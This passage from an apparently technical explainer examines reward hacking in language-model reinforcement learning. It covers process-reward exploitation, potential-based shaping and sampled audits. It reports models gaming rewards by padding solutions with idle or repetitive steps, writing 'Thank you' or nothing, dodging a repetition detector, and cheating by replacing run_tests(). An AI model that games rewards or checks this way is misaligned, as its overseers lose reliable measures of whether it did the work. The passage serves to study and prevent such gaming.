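The process reward model may have overrated useless steps because of how Gao and colleagues labeled its training data. They had another model complete each partial solution eight times and labeled its last step correct if any completion reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing usually passes this test because it doesn't prevent the other model from solving the problem.

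Two proposed corrections keep extra steps from increasing the total reward. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. *Delta* subtracts the next step's score from the current one, so the scores add up to that of the first step no matter how many follow. With both applied, accuracy was 31.44%. This prevented the collapse, but accuracy was less than one point higher than with the reward for right answers.

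### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, replaces the sum of the step scores with the lowest score. Suppose a solution has two sensible opening steps that score 0.9 each and a wrong calculation that scores −0.5. Adding two more opening steps like these would raise the sum from 1.3 to 3.1, but the lowest score would stay at −0.5 however many the model added.

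When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the sum, it learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem, and training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five math tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. When it was trained with the lowest score instead, its best saved version averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for right answers.

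The model still exploited the reward. At around step 270, the step scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model reads a solution from beginning to end, so its score for a harmless first step cannot reflect that no solution follows.

Adding a reward for right answers on about 800 of the 8,000 problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from one small test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average on the other four rose only 0.6 points. But two other models also improved, by 2.0 and 3.0 points on average, so checking a tenth of the problems probably helps.

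Rewarding right answers did not fully prevent exploitation. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, a model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. These earned full credit, and training collapsed within five steps. Using a detector to give repetitive solutions a score of 0 did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

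### Additions that cancel out

Developers can also design step-level credit so that it adds up to the same total for every attempt. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method, called *potential-based shaping*. The developer assigns each state a *potential*, an estimate of how promising it is. For each step, the model receives the usual reward plus

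added reward = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

where γ is again the discount on future rewards. Without a discount (γ = 1), the additions over three steps from state 0 to state 3 are

(P1 − P0) + (P2 − P1) + (P3 − P2) = P3 − P0

The potentials in the middle cancel. If the potential is 0 whenever an attempt ends, the additions sum to −P0. All attempts at a task start in the same state, so this sum is the same for all of them, and the best behavior with the additions is also the best without them.

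In the search example, suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of searches so far. An agent that makes twelve idle searches collects 1.2 while searching and loses 1.2 when it answers, because the potential drops to 0. A wrong answer then earns 0 in total and a right answer earns 1, regardless of how many searches the agent made. If the developer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the agent keeps the 1.2 and can again raise its reward by making idle searches.

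A potential that is a poor estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change which behavior is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* proves that any other kind of addition to the reward may change the best behavior, unless the developer knows more about the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which behavior earns the most reward.

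Delta resembles shaping, but its additions sum to the score of the first step. The model writes that step, so Delta can still favor a solution with an impressive opening. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) introduces two alternatives for tasks with checkable answers, GRM and ADOPS. GRM subtracts a solution's average step score from each of its step scores. Scores of 1, 1, −1 and 1 become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 0. ADOPS adjusts the step scores only as much as needed to keep right answers above wrong ones.

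Forbes and colleagues applied each method to about 84,000 existing solutions and checked which ones earned the highest total reward for their question.

| Reward | Wrong but earned the highest total | Right but did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original step scores | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADOPS | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are shares of all solutions. The zeros follow from how both methods work, and Forbes and colleagues did not train a model with either. The table therefore shows that both methods remove the incentive to hack, but not that a model would learn better with them.

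### Where language-model training departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Text generation by a language model fits this well if the state includes everything written so far. Other assumptions are easier to break. *Length Value Model* (2026) lists two: the shaping must use the same discount as the rest of the reward, and the potential must stay fixed while the model trains.

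Researchers have extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. But the added rewards still have to cancel. If a judge gives a state 0.5 when the model enters it, and an updated judge gives the same state 0.4 when the model leaves it, the model keeps 0.1 of added reward.

The effect of shaping also depends on how training assigns credit. If GRPO gives each attempt a single score, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt in a group and leaves the advantages unchanged. Shaping can speed up learning only if training credits steps separately. But if each step is credited only with the amount added at that step, as in short-sighted training such as MONA, later subtractions don't count against the step that earned the credit, and the guarantee no longer holds.

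The theorem also applies only to the best possible behavior. Training stops long before a language model reaches it, so shaping can still influence which imperfect habits the model learns.

### Checking a random sample

All these methods work best when the developer knows the result of every attempt. When results are too expensive for that, the developer can score every artifact and check a random share p of the results. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the score of each checked attempt with the formula

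corrected score = cheap score + (result − cheap score) / p

and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose a worthless plan has a cheap score of 0.9 and the developer checks 10% of plans. The plan scores 0.9 if it escapes the check and 0.9 − 0.9/0.1 = −8.1 if it doesn't. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−8.1) = 0, which is what the plan is worth.

The average is right, but individual scores vary enormously, and GRPO handles extreme scores badly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that one extremely low score in a group of eight gets an advantage of only about −2.5, while the others all get nearly the same positive advantage. Training then reinforces any cheating answers that escaped the check.

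Li and colleagues tested several ways to choose which answers to check. They used the programming task with the replaceable `run_tests()` function and started with a model that cheated in about 24% of its answers. They ran a full test suite on about a third of the answers that had passed the replaceable tests, and scored cheating answers well below honest failures.

| Answers checked | Cheating in the last 10 of 40 steps |
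|---|---|
| None | 53.40% |
| Single answers at random | 45.62–55.78% |
| Whole groups at random | 36.33–51.68% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | Near 0% |

The last method also needed about half as many checks as the random methods. It works because a cheating answer gains most when few others in its group pass. In a group of 16, if only one answer passes, its advantage is 3.75, but if twelve pass, each has an advantage of 0.56. The method failed when the developers checked only 10% of passing answers, but succeeded when they checked 20%.

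The penalty was as important as the choice of which answers to check. If every passing answer in a group cheats and the developer scores them all as failures, the whole group has the same score and the model learns nothing from it. Even when Li and colleagues checked every passing answer, between 1.37% and 21.09% of answers still cheated at the end if cheating was treated as ordinary failure. With the penalty, this kind of cheating disappeared.

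Random checks have done better in other studies. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), checking a random quarter of accepted answers was enough to reduce cheating and increase correct answers on a simple digit task. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a chat model on scores from a small reward model and checked some answers with larger reward models. They penalized answers that the small model had overrated, and set the penalty in inverse proportion to the chance of a check.

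Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Without checks, other models acting as judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. This rose to only 67.2% when 2% of answers were checked, but to 71.4% when 20% were. Large penalties produced such extreme advantage values that a few answers dominated each update.

In that experiment, random checks improved the answers about as much per check as checks aimed at suspicious answers. Targeted checks also gave the model a threshold to stay below, and slightly more answers than expected fell just under it, though the difference from random checks could be chance. The two experiments on choosing which answers to check don't establish when random selection is enough, because they used different tasks, penalties and training algorithms, and Li and colleagues started with a model that already cheated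 often.

### What each method costs and leaves open

| Method | What the developer needs | What a model can still exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The result of every attempt | Idle steps in attempts that succeed |
| Cap | Only a limit on the artifact's credit | Easy credit up to the limit, especially when every attempt fails |
| Shaping | The result of every attempt and a potential for every state | Additions that fail to cancel |
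| Random sample | The results of some attempts | Unchecked attempts, if the share or the penalty is too small |

With any of these methods, a model can also exploit errors in how the developer measures results.

If results are easy to measure, a gate with a cap is the simplest choice, provided the model sometimes succeeds. Shaping is more useful when successes are so rare that a gate would almost never open, because it can guide failed attempts without rewarding failure overall. It requires a training method that gives credit to separate steps.

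If results are expensive, a cap limits the damage, but the developer can't use it to find out whether the artifact's score still predicts success. They can find out by checking the results of a random sample, whose size they can choose, but even a small sample can be too expensive. Checking 10% of the plans from one pass through Goel and colleagues' machine learning goals would mean carrying out about 2,700 research projects.
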